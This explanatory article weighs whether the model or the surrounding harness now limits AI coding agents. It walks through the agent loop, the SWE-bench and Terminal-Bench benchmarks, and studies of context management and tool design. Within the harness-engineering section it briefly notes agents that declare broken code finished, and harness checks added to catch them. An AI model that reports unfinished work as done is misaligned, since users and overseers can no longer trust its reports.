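# Is the AI model or the product around it now the main bottleneck for AI coding tools?

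## What makes up an AI coding tool, and what would a bottleneck be?

An AI coding tool is a program that uses a language model to write, change or explain software. The model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text and code, that continues the text it is given. It cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The rest of the program, called the harness, gives the model tools, chooses what it sees and carries out its actions. Coding tools from different makers sometimes run on the same model. Programmers, investors and tool makers disagree about whether the model or the harness now holds these products back.

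The products come in four common forms. Autocomplete proposes the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Chat in an editor takes a question or instruction in a side panel and returns an explanation, or an edit for the programmer to accept. An agent in a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands) works through a whole task in repeated steps on the programmer's machine. An agent in the cloud does the same on a remote machine, and the programmer comes back later to a finished change. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, inline assistants see only the current file, while an agent can search the whole project and make coordinated edits across it.

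A tool's interface is a poor guide to what is inside it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, comes as a terminal program, a cloud service and an editor extension, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that one harness runs all three. Claude Code likewise uses the same loop in its terminal, desktop, editor and web versions. The larger difference is between tools that answer once and tools that act, look at the result and act again. Most of the argument about bottlenecks concerns the second kind.

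*Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) defines the harness broadly, quoting Viv Trivedy: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." That includes the standing instructions, the tools and their descriptions, the isolated environment where commands run, the rules for handing work to other agents, and the logs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model paired with a harness, and divides the harness into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, stored state, and verification with governance. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold".

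The two parts overlap slightly. Codex ships with separate instruction files for particular models, so part of its harness is text that OpenAI tailored to one model. The harness also determines when to shorten a conversation that is too long for the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at one step, but a model may write the summary.

### One bug fix, step by step

Django, a framework for building websites in Python, once had a bug that let usernames end with a line break. Its two username validators each used a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix was to replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two places in one file. Suppose a programmer asks an agent in a terminal to fix this bug. The run below is invented, but its mechanics follow Bolin's account of Codex.

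The programmer asks the tool to fix a bug that lets through usernames with a trailing newline. The harness then builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, the rules on file and network access, any conventions the project has written down, the current folder, and finally the request. It sends the prompt to the model as tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) used to count and price the model's input and output.

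The model's first output is text requesting a search of the project for "UsernameValidator". The harness checks that its rules allow the command, runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model sees only what the harness includes in that prompt. In Codex, every call repeats the full conversation so far because the model's server doesn't store it between calls.

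The search results include a file named `validators.py`. The model outputs a request to read it, and the harness fetches the contents. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, classifies material in the prompt by whether the model requested it, a human requested it, or the agent software always loads it at a certain point. Here the model requested the file. If the project had a file of coding conventions, the harness would have loaded it at the start whether or not the model needed it.

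To make the edit, the model has to work out from the pattern why a line break gets through, then write the replacement. The harness does not supply the explanation. It writes the new text to disk, first asking the programmer for permission if its settings require it. Claude Code also saves a copy of the file before the change so that the programmer can undo it. Suppose the model corrects the first validator and overlooks the second.

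Django's existing tests had not caught the bug, so the model writes two short tests, one for each validator, and sends a request to run them. The harness runs them and returns the output. Some harnesses run tests automatically after every edit, so the harness starts the test run instead of the model.

One test fails. The error text is now part of the prompt, and the model uses it to identify the second validator and write the same correction there. The harness applies the edit and runs the tests again at the model's request, and both pass.

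The run ends when the model writes a message to the programmer instead of another tool request. Bolin describes this message as the stop signal that returns control to the user. Nothing in this basic loop checks that the work is right. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, such a run stops when Claude, the model, judges the task complete or needs more context. Osmani describes a stricter harness that intercepts the attempt to finish and sends the model back to work toward a stated goal.

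If the agent had stopped after the first edit, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the harness was at fault. The model might have read both validators and missed the second. The harness might have cut the file short, or had no rule requiring a test run before the end. The user would see the same half-finished fix in each case, and either a stronger model or a better harness might have prevented it.

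### What a pass rate counts

To compare agents, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. Three of them recur throughout the debate about models and harnesses.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems, including the Django username bug, that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and filtered out faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. Each problem pairs a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that resolved it. The agent gets the report or request and the code from before the change, but never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is resolved, while others already passed and must still pass. The agent solves a problem only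 if every test passes.

It would be too small for *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the same two groups of tests but excludes edits of ten lines or fewer. Its reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The 1,865 problems come from 41 code repositories. Deng and colleagues published 731 of the problems, kept 858 private to check later for overfitting, and drew the other 276 from code that startups own. The public problems span Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes. Each task description also lists detailed requirements and, where necessary, the exact function names that the tests expect. This makes the scoring fairer but narrows what the benchmark covers. Deng and colleagues say it measures whether an agent can carry out a well-specified change, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous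 one.

Terminal-Bench tests more than coding, with tasks in security, scientific computing and system administration, all done through a terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computer environment), a set of tests and a working reference solution. The tests examine what Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page calls "the final container state", so an agent may reach the goal by any route.

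The tasks in Terminal-Bench change between versions, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, and version 3.0 replaced them with 74 harder ones in seven domains. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Two of the eight were "saturated", meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them in five attempts out of five. The command that starts a run specifies the agent and the model separately, and each score applies to that pair. Terminal-Bench also has its own agent for comparing models, Terminus, which is deliberately plain. Its only tool is a terminal that the model operates by sending keystrokes.

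A pass rate is the share of tasks whose tests pass after the agent's work. There is no partial credit, so the half-finished Django fix would score the same as no fix. Scores are also coarser for small sets of tasks, since one task is worth 1.1 percentage points in a set of 89 and 0.2 points in a set of 500.

A score of 100% is also not always possible without cheating or luck. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the benchmark. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. Other problems had leaked into training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the Django username task, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark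 in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) had estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. A failure caused by a broken task can be mistaken for a limit of the model or the harness, and a memorized fix can make a harness's search tools look unnecessary.

### Three senses of "bottleneck"

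Guo and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck in agent performance lies in the model, the harness or the coupling between them. People who answer that question often interpret it differently. To keep these interpretations apart, let *q*(*m*, *h*) be the quality of model *m*'s results in harness *h*, measured for instance by the pass rate.

In one sense, the bottleneck is whatever limits the quality of results, *q*. The model is the bottleneck if no change to the harness would raise *q* by much, and the harness is the bottleneck if a better model would add little with the same harness. This is hard to establish because nobody can try every possible harness. A model that fails a task in all existing harnesses may succeed in one built next year.

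"Bottleneck" can also mean the part of the tool where a little more effort would help most. Which part that is depends on *q*, on how much money and work each improvement takes, and on who is making it. A small company may be able to improve its harness in a week but have no means of training a better model. For that company, the harness is the bottleneck in this sense, even if the model causes most of its failures.

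Investors usually care instead about what separates rivals. For companies A and B, this is the difference *q*(*m*<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>A</sub>) − *q*(*m*<sub>B</sub>, *h*<sub>B</sub>). If both use the same model, the whole difference comes from their harnesses, no matter how much the model affects each score.

In an invented example, companies A and B rent the same model at the same price. Of 100 tasks, the model fails 30 in every harness anyone has tried. A's harness completes 60 of the other 70, and B's completes 50. The model limits both companies to 70 tasks, but the ten-task gap between them comes entirely from their harnesses. B would gain most by matching A's harness, which could add up to ten tasks without any model training.

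Then a better model comes out, and both companies rent it on the first day. It solves 15 of the 30 hard tasks in either harness, so A rises to 75 and B to 65. The new model helps B's customers more than copying A's harness could have, but B is still ten tasks behind A.

The example assumes that the new model works equally well in both harnesses and that A and B have equal access to it. If the model worked better in A's harness, the gap would widen through a pairing effect, a gain that appears only with a particular combination of model and harness. If A trained the model itself and kept it from B for six months, the model would both limit the results and create a difference between the rivals.

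## Why do some people say the model is no longer the limit?

The argument that the product now matters more than the model has three premises:

1. The best models score almost alike on programming tasks.
2. Every tool maker can rent those models, so none has a lasting advantage in the model itself.
3. The same model produces better results in some tools than in others.

Advocates conclude that product engineering, meaning the harness, the code search and the workflow, decides which tool wins.

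Some people hold a strong version of this conclusion, that the model hardly matters. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) comes close in *Aftermarket Harnesses*, where he writes that harnesses affect performance more than models do. His main evidence is a test in which GPT-5.5 scored about 26 points higher in Cursor, a third-party tool, than in OpenAI's own Codex. The modest version is that among tools with comparable models, the better product wins. The newsletter writer rickhigh similarly argues that the model is as important as before but is not the whole agent.

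When two tools run the same model, any difference in their results is almost by definition due to the product around it. This does not mean that a better model would add little, or that a buyer can ignore which model a tool runs.

Osmani argues that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. Suppose the great model scores 80 in a great harness and 50 in a bad one, while the decent model scores 60 and 30. Osmani's claim holds, 60 to 50, but switching from the decent model to the great one still adds 20 points in either harness. A bad enough harness can make even a great model perform poorly, so to show that the model is no longer the main limit, we would need to compare how much scores vary among the harnesses people actually use with how much they vary among the models people would actually choose.

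### From code search to context engineering

The idea is older than today's coding agents. Steve Yegge, a programmer then at the code-search company Sourcegraph, made an early version of the argument in March 2023 in *Cheating is all you need*. He wrote that models learn from enormous amounts of text, but not from a customer's private code. Context windows at the time held between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, or at most about 100,000 characters by his estimate, far less than a large company's code. A tool therefore had to choose which code to send with each question, and Yegge thought this choice was the only way to affect the quality of the answer. He considered the models "all about the same" and expected rivals to copy each other's interfaces and workflows. He thought the winners would have a "data moat", meaning access to data that others lacked, and a fast way to search it. Sourcegraph had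 spent ten years building code search, and the essay ends by introducing the company's new assistant, Cody.

In a follow-up, Sourcegraph said that every competitor already did prompt writing and interface design, among other things, and that these gave no lasting advantage. The early argument was therefore narrower than the present one. It held that the advantage came from retrieval and that most other product work was easy to copy.

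By 2025 people were using a broader term, "context engineering". *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* quotes Bharani Subramaniam of Thoughtworks, who defines it as "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result". This includes code search, project conventions, tool descriptions and summaries of earlier work. Selection is still necessary with larger context windows, because agents become less effective when they get too much material, and every token costs money.

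Forrester's *2025* (2025), a post by an analyst at the research firm, called that year's model improvements incremental for code generation and said that innovation had moved to context engineering. The analyst worries most about "agent drift", in which an agent quickly builds a feature that ignores the project's database design or breaks something elsewhere. The analyst's remedy is a folder of text files that the agent reads before it starts, covering the plan, current status, architecture, style rules and what counts as finished work. The analyst reports a notable improvement from personal use but gives no measurements, and ends the post by inviting readers to book a guidance session.

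Agent drift can happen because information is missing or because the model doesn't look for it, and only the first cause is clearly a limit outside the model. If a team decided on a database design in a meeting and never wrote it down, no model can work it out. If the design is already in the code, a better model might look for it before making changes.

### Harness engineering in 2026

The term "harness engineering" spread in February 2026. Osmani credits Viv Trivedy with coining it. Böckeler's *Harness Engineering* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have taken the word from a recent blog post by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto. Tessl's *Harness Engineering* lists "engineer the harness" as one step in Hashimoto's account of how he adopted AI. This step involved building tools that an agent calls to check its own work.

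Osmani describes harness engineering as changing the system after each mistake so that the agent cannot repeat it. If the agent ignores a convention, the engineer adds the convention to its instructions. If it runs a destructive command, the engineer adds a script that blocks such commands. If it keeps declaring broken code finished, the engineer adds an automatic check that returns the errors to the agent. Context engineering changes what the model reads, while harness engineering also adds rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model writes. HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for coding agents, describes most agent failures as configuration problems. Osmani agrees, calling the gap between what models can do and what users see them do "largely a harness gap".

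The best-known example comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex. They merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, and the product grew to about a million lines of code. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time manual coding would have taken.

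Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on an underspecified environment, not on Codex. When Codex failed, the engineers looked for what it was missing. They moved design decisions from chat messages into the project's files, where Codex could read them. They first tried one large instruction file, but it left less room for the task and became outdated, so they replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. They also had Codex write linters, programs that check code against rules, and include instructions for fixing each violation in the error messages. Once Codex was producing code faster than people could test it, human testing became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex access to the running application's screens and logs.

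This is good evidence that work outside the model can improve results. It is weaker evidence about what limits them, because the team did not repeat the project with a weaker model, which might have failed even with good documentation. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain software. She also found little in the account about checking that the product worked as intended.

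The project also doesn't show which coding tool will win. Böckeler's later article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), distinguishes the harness that a tool maker builds in from the outer harness that users add for their own projects. Most of what Lopopolo describes belongs to the outer harness. Documents, tests and linters are ordinary files, so a team could take many of them to a competing tool. Böckeler also writes that such harnesses are limited because neither automatic checks nor AI reviewers reliably detect when an agent has misdiagnosed a problem or misunderstood its instructions.

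Many of these advocates have something to sell. Sourcegraph sold code search, Forrester sells advice and Thoughtworks sells consulting. Tunguz invests in software startups, few of which could afford to train a leading model. OpenAI sells both the model and the harness, and it benefits if customers respond to poor results by improving their own projects instead of switching models. Their accounts may still be accurate, but most come from projects where nobody kept the model or the harness constant.

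### The reply from the "bitter lesson"

The opposing case starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that in games such as chess and Go, methods relying on more computation repeatedly beat systems built around human knowledge. On this view, much of a coding tool's harness consists of workarounds for a weak model, which a stronger model doesn't need and which may even hold it back. The harness should therefore stay thin, with few instructions and a small number of general tools.

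Yegge now makes this case himself. In a March 2026 conversation described in O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, he said that programmers who write rules or parsers to do what a model could do go against the lesson. He makes an exception for code that saves tokens. He also builds Gas Town, an open-source program that coordinates many agents and counts as a harness under Osmani's broad definition.

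In June 2025, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described a precedent on the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Developers had built elaborate systems that called models such as GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models, which came later and work through a problem before answering, needed only the question, and the extra machinery often made the results worse. Brown expects the same to happen to current scaffolds and said that "the ideal harness is no harness".

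Brown was describing where he thought things were going. He said a scaffold is worth having if it improves a product today, but developers should not spend six months building something they may discard six months later. When people began testing models on Pokémon, he wanted to run OpenAI's o3 without a harness, though it did not get very far. He preferred to improve the model instead of building a harness for it. A laboratory can make that choice more easily than a company that has to sell a working tool this month. Even without a harness, Brown had no objection to giving a model some tools, such as one that checks whether a chess move is legal.

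Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, describes the same trade-off. The blogger ayushjj reports in *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model* that Cherny's team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. Cherny roughly estimates that engineering work around the model can extend its capability by 10–20% in some area. The alternative is to wait for the next model. Waiting makes sense if the aim is the best result next year, but less so for a company trying to beat a rival that will get the same new model on the same day, because a temporary harness advantage may be the only one available.

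Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) provides the most concrete evidence for thin harnesses. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's request, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its own coding evaluations. The old prompt included a rule to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. That rule prevented many bad comments from older models, but it was wrong for complex code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt replaces it with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

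The deleted text was no longer useful enough to keep, but the harness as a whole did not shrink by 80%. Anthropic moved its guidance on code review and verification into separate files that the model loads when needed. It also keeps the full descriptions of some tools out of the prompt until the model searches for them. Claude Code also has more tools than it used to.

The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* describes Cherny's procedure for every new model. The team deletes the whole prompt, runs the product, watches where the model fails, and restores only the lines that fix those failures. Cherny uses "product overhang" for abilities that a model has but no product lets it use, and "hobbling" for products that hinder the model. He therefore agrees with Osmani that the product limits the results, but his remedy starts with removing parts, while Osmani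 mostly adds them after failures.

Some parts of a harness make up for a model's weaknesses, and others give it access to things that even a more capable model could not reach on its own. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, told Cherny that his team kept removing instructions from its scaffolding because "the model has just outgrown the harness". In the same conversation, published as Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet*, he also described giving Ramp's internal agent more tools, including access to the company's code, messages and monitoring systems.

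Michael Bolin, who leads open-source development of Codex at OpenAI, told Turing Post in March 2026 that the model would "dominate the experience". His team keeps the harness small. Codex has no special tool for reading files because the model can use ordinary terminal commands. But the harness, rather than the model, handles security by restricting which files a command can read or change. It also has to be reliable, since the model can do nothing if the harness crashes. Bolin expects more of the work to move into the model but still sees plenty of room for innovation in the harness.

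In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer who had been building whole applications with Claude wrote that every part of a harness, the software around the model, reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. The engineer tested which parts were no longer needed. An earlier harness had repeatedly restarted the agent with an empty context window, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its perceived context limit. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer removed the restarts. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for over two hours, so the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages.

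The two parts that survived were a planner, which turned a brief request into a full specification, and a separate evaluator, which tried out the finished application. The evaluator was a waste of money on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it helped on harder ones. In a music production program, it found a record button that captured no sound. The engineer concluded that better models change which harnesses are useful but don't reduce the number of useful ones. This conclusion rests on a handful of applications that the engineer judged personally, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

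The AI labs have a commercial interest here too, since they sell models and gain when customers expect the next one to solve their problems. They also keep working on their harnesses. For example, Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing the model.

### What would confirm or refute each premise?

Researchers could test whether the best models score almost alike by running them in the same harness on the same tasks, with enough reruns to measure chance variation. Small gaps would support the idea, while large gaps that recur across different sets of tasks would count against it. The tasks must be hard enough to reveal a difference, because models that have nearly solved a benchmark will all get similar scores on it.

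The argument assumes equal access, meaning that third-party tools get the leading models as soon as first-party tools do, on similar terms. A laboratory can break that assumption by withholding its best model, cutting off a competitor or charging its own product much less. A company that can adjust its harness before a model's release also has a head start.

Running the same model in different harnesses (the software around the model) can show whether it does better in some tools than in others. The model version, tasks, and time and token limits must stay the same, and the gap in scores must exceed the variation between reruns. The evidence for a harness effect would be weaker if the gap disappeared under equal limits or came from one badly configured tool. Researchers should also test several models in each of several harnesses, because a harness that suits one model may not suit another.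 Willison (2026) relays an OpenAI engineer's account that the company trains its Codex models for the Codex harness. Testing several models would also show whether scores vary more between harnesses or between models, and so test the stronger claim that the harness now matters more than the model.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that competitors cannot quickly copy a better harness. Osmani himself thinks the leading agents' harnesses are becoming more alike while their models remain different. A harness advantage would support the conclusion if it lasted through several model releases and drew customers away from tools with weaker results. If rivals matched each improvement within weeks, harnesses could still limit every tool's results without determining which tool succeeds.

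If the bitter-lesson reply is right, removing a given part of the harness should reduce performance less with each new generation of models. Researchers could test this by removing the same parts for older and newer models and comparing the drops in performance. If the drops shrank toward zero for planning and instructions but not for testing, security or access to information, each side would be right about different parts of the harness.

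## How does a harness change what a model can do?

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that the harness matters. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench. The model solved 11.0% of them with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models.

The new interface showed a file 100 lines at a time. Its search command returned at most 50 results, with a message to narrow the query if there were more. Its edit command replaced a range of lines and immediately showed the result, and the harness discarded any edit that introduced a syntax error. The pass rate fell to 10.3% without the edit command, to 15.0% with the edit command but no syntax check, and to 12.7% when the model saw whole files. A search tool that showed one match at a time led to a lower pass rate than no special search tool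 (12.0% compared with 15.7%), because the model paged through every match and used up its budget.

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points is a little high because only the SWE-agent runs had a worked demonstration in the prompt. The gain is 7 points if both setups get the demonstration and 9 if neither does.

GPT-4 Turbo needed the help of a specialized interface because it often made editing errors. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed the syntax check. Models have since become much better at using a command line. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) calls the 2024 conclusion partly stale, citing mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that offers only a command line and still solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified. That score and the 2024 one come from different sets of tasks, but a high score clearly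 no longer requires a specialized interface. Testing whether such an interface still helps requires comparing results with and without it on the same model.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made many such comparisons in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a small harness in which they could change context management, the set of actions and planning while keeping the rest of the loop fixed. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. Each model ran SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under 22 settings, for 176 combinations in all. Twenty of the settings paired five context strategies with four window sizes, one removed planning, and one gave the model only a command line. They ran each task once per setting, so small differences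 may be chance, especially on Terminal-Bench.

### Context management

An agent's prompt grows with every step, mostly from tool use. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that when the model GLM 5.1 ran on Terminal-Bench 2.0, tool output made up 56% of the tokens in its prompts and its tool requests another 28%. Old tool output is so the obvious thing to cut, and SWE-agent was already doing this in 2024 by collapsing all but the last five results into one line each.

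Fan and colleagues' fullest strategy never touches the beginning of the history, which holds the instructions and the task. It also keeps the latest turns word for word, up to 30% of the usable window and always at least two turns. Only the region in between can shrink. After each step the harness counts the tokens in the history and proceeds as follows:

1. Below 60% of the usable window, it changes nothing.
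2. At 60% or more, it saves each bulky tool output in the middle region to a file and puts a short stub in its place. The stub gives the number of lines and characters removed, and an ID that the model can use to recall the original.
3. If the history still takes up 85% or more, it makes a separate call to the same model for a summary of the oldest part of the middle region. The summary has fixed headings, such as the goal, the files touched, errors and the next step, and it replaces the events it covers.

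As an example with invented numbers, suppose the usable window is 100,000 tokens, so the thresholds are 60,000 and 85,000. The history has reached 61,000 tokens, with 5,000 for the instructions and task, 28,000 in the middle region and 28,000 in recent turns. Five old file listings and test logs take up 20,000 tokens of the middle region. The harness replaces each with a 40-token stub, 200 tokens in total, which reduces the history to 41,200. Because this is below 85,000, the harness doesn't write a summary.

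As the run continues, the harness keeps replacing bulky output that has moved into the middle region with stubs, but it keeps the model's own messages and edits, which accumulate. Eventually the history reaches 87,000 tokens even with every stub in place: 5,000 at the start, 52,000 in the middle and 30,000 in recent turns. The model then condenses the oldest 40,000 tokens of the middle region into a 2,000-token summary, which reduces the history to 49,000 tokens.

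Both steps lose detail. If one of the stubs replaced the contents of `validators.py` in the Django task, the stub would still show that the model had read the file, but the model would have to read it again to get the code.

The researchers compared this strategy with stubs alone, recallable stubs, summaries alone and no management at all, in which case a run ends when its window overflows. These are the pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for no management and for the full strategy, at the smallest and largest windows:

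| Model | None, 32k | Full, 32k | None, 128k | Full, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 12.6% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With a 32k context window and no context management, the largest Nemotron model did worse than the smallest. Most runs had run out of room. On average across the models, 78.7% overflowed at 32k, compared with 8.7% at 128k. No run overflowed under any of the four management strategies. Their average gain over no management shrank as the window grew, from 35.7 points at 32k to 15.9 at 64k, 5.5 at 96k and 2.7 at 128k. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

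Runs with context management went through the same phases of work as runs without it, in much the same order, but they lasted long enough to reach editing and testing. This is why the full management strategy in a 32k window scored within about four points of no management in a window four times as large, and for one model scored higher.

Whether a harness has a strategy matters much more than which one it uses. At 128k, the four strategies were within 2.4 points of each other for every model on SWE-bench Verified. Recall was almost useless, since models rarely asked for the saved output and having the option to do so didn't improve their results. The staged strategy was the cheapest of the four for seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, because cheap stubs delayed expensive summaries.

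This limits what the large gains show about competition between products, because a tool that halts when its context window fills is a weak baseline. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that seven automatically shorten the history when it reaches a threshold. Claude Code, one of the seven, does so within 13,000 tokens of the effective limit.

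*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar effect with a different method. The baseline again kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The modified harness began to shorten old tool results once the prompt filled half the window, without any model-written summaries. It kept the newest four results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, under a length limit that halved each time a result's age doubled.

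With a window of 20,480 tokens, the change helped the open-weight model Qwen3.6 completely solve 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 43. Three other open-weight models also improved on the same tasks, from 22 to 53, 16 to 25, and 32 to 54. With a window of 49,152 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 72 of 316 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, up from 31.

Context handling may not explain all of the improvement. The modified harness also corrected certain commands and sent the model a reminder when it kept repeating itself. Across the 169 Qwen3.6 runs, the harness shortened context in 140, corrected commands in 117 and sent reminders in 31. Lewis did not test the three separately. The modified runs also used about twice as many prompt tokens as the baseline runs, 81 million against 38 million, because they often kept working after the baseline runs had stopped.

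The gain vanished with a window of 262,144 tokens. Qwen3.6 solved 102 of the 169 tasks in the baseline harness and 101 in the modified one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 101 and 99. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, Qwen3.6 still passed more of the individual tests in the modified harness, but it completed only five tasks in each.

The wide window without shortening also solved more tasks than the narrow window with shortening, 102 against 72. Shortening recovered about half of the loss from the narrow window. This estimate is rough because Lewis tested the window sizes at different times and ran each task only once.

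Both studies had to impose small context windows to get these effects. Lewis's smallest window is smaller than the largest ones Yegge described in 2023. In ordinary use, coding agents reach the limit in only some sessions. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of recorded sessions, found that the history was cut sharply near its limit at least once in 4.5% of Claude sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions.

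### Typed tools or a command line

A harness can give the model a set of typed tools, each with a name and fixed fields to fill in, or just a command line. Fan and colleagues' typed set had separate tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files, fetching web pages, and running commands.

Their edit tool takes a file path, the exact text to replace and the new text. An edit fails if the model has not read the file, or if the old text appears more than once and the model has not specified that every instance should be replaced. In the Django task, both validators contain the same pattern, so trying to replace it in only the first would have failed and pointed the model to the second. After each edit to a Python file, the harness also checks for errors such as undefined names.

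With only a command line, the model writes its own commands or scripts to do the same work. A single command could correct both validators, but it could also change a line it shouldn't, without warning.

Fan and colleagues tested the action set and planning with a 128k window and the full context strategy. The table gives pass rates on both benchmarks, with SWE-bench Verified first in each cell and Terminal-Bench 2.1 second:

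| Model | Typed tools and plan | No plan | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 13.5% | 13.6% / 9.0% | 10.2% / 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 28.1% | 46.6% / 28.1% | 42.4% / 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 44.9% | 67.8% / 46.1% | 69.4% / 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% / 37.1% | 69.0% / 39.3% | 45.4% / 43.8% |

Without typed tools, the smallest model solved less than half as many tasks. It kept calling tools it had seen in training but that the harness no longer offered, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with only a command line, and its cost on SWE-bench Verified fell by about half. It needed fewer steps because it combined several operations in one command and made larger edits.

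Mistral had the best SWE-bench Verified score of the four models with typed tools, but it lost 23 points without them, and almost a third of its command-line runs on that benchmark ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the command line, removing the typed tools seemed to help, although the cost went up. What a model practiced in training may therefore matter as much as its general ability.

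*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a harness with fifteen tools, but a model typically uses only two of them, one for running commands and one for editing. Anthropic's models prefer an editor that replaces matching text, while OpenAI's prefer OpenAI's own patch format. An editor that suits one family could therefore put another at a disadvantage, so the effect of a harness could depend on which model it is paired with.

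Fan and colleagues' comparison also changes several things at once, since the command-line version lost the automatic checks as well as the typed tools. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to isolate the effect of the tools' form. They built six interfaces that gave a model roughly the same abilities and ran each one ten times on 65 bug fixes with Qwen3-Coder 30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's pass rate was about the same with all six interfaces.

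The interfaces did affect reliability, which Xu and colleagues measured by estimating how often nine attempts at the same task would all succeed. Adding simple typed tools to the command line raised that figure from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model, but only from 25.2% to 28.3% for Sonnet 4.5. With the typed tools, Qwen3-Coder issued fewer malformed commands and made fewer broken edits. The two stronger models used more tokens with them, because they split up work they would otherwise have done in a single command. A scratchpad for writing down thoughts made little difference to any model.

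Qwen3-Coder has about as many parameters as the smallest Nemotron model, but its performance did not collapse without typed tools. The Nemotron result therefore looks more like a mismatch between training and harness than a general property of small models.

The crossed experiment by Yang, Yu and Desell tested two commercial products with closed models: Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each product ran with three different toolsets: its normal tools, a command line with read-only browsing tools, and a single tool for running code. The experiment used 100 bug fixes and 93 computation tasks, each run three times. For each product and task type, pass rates differed by no more than three points across the toolsets.

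Costs varied much more. The single code tool was 25% cheaper than the next cheapest option on computation tasks with Claude Code, and 20% cheaper on bug fixes with Codex. On bug fixes with Claude Code it was 14% more expensive, though that difference could be due to chance. Outside programming, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) likewise reports no detectable improvement on office work from adding typed tools to a command line.

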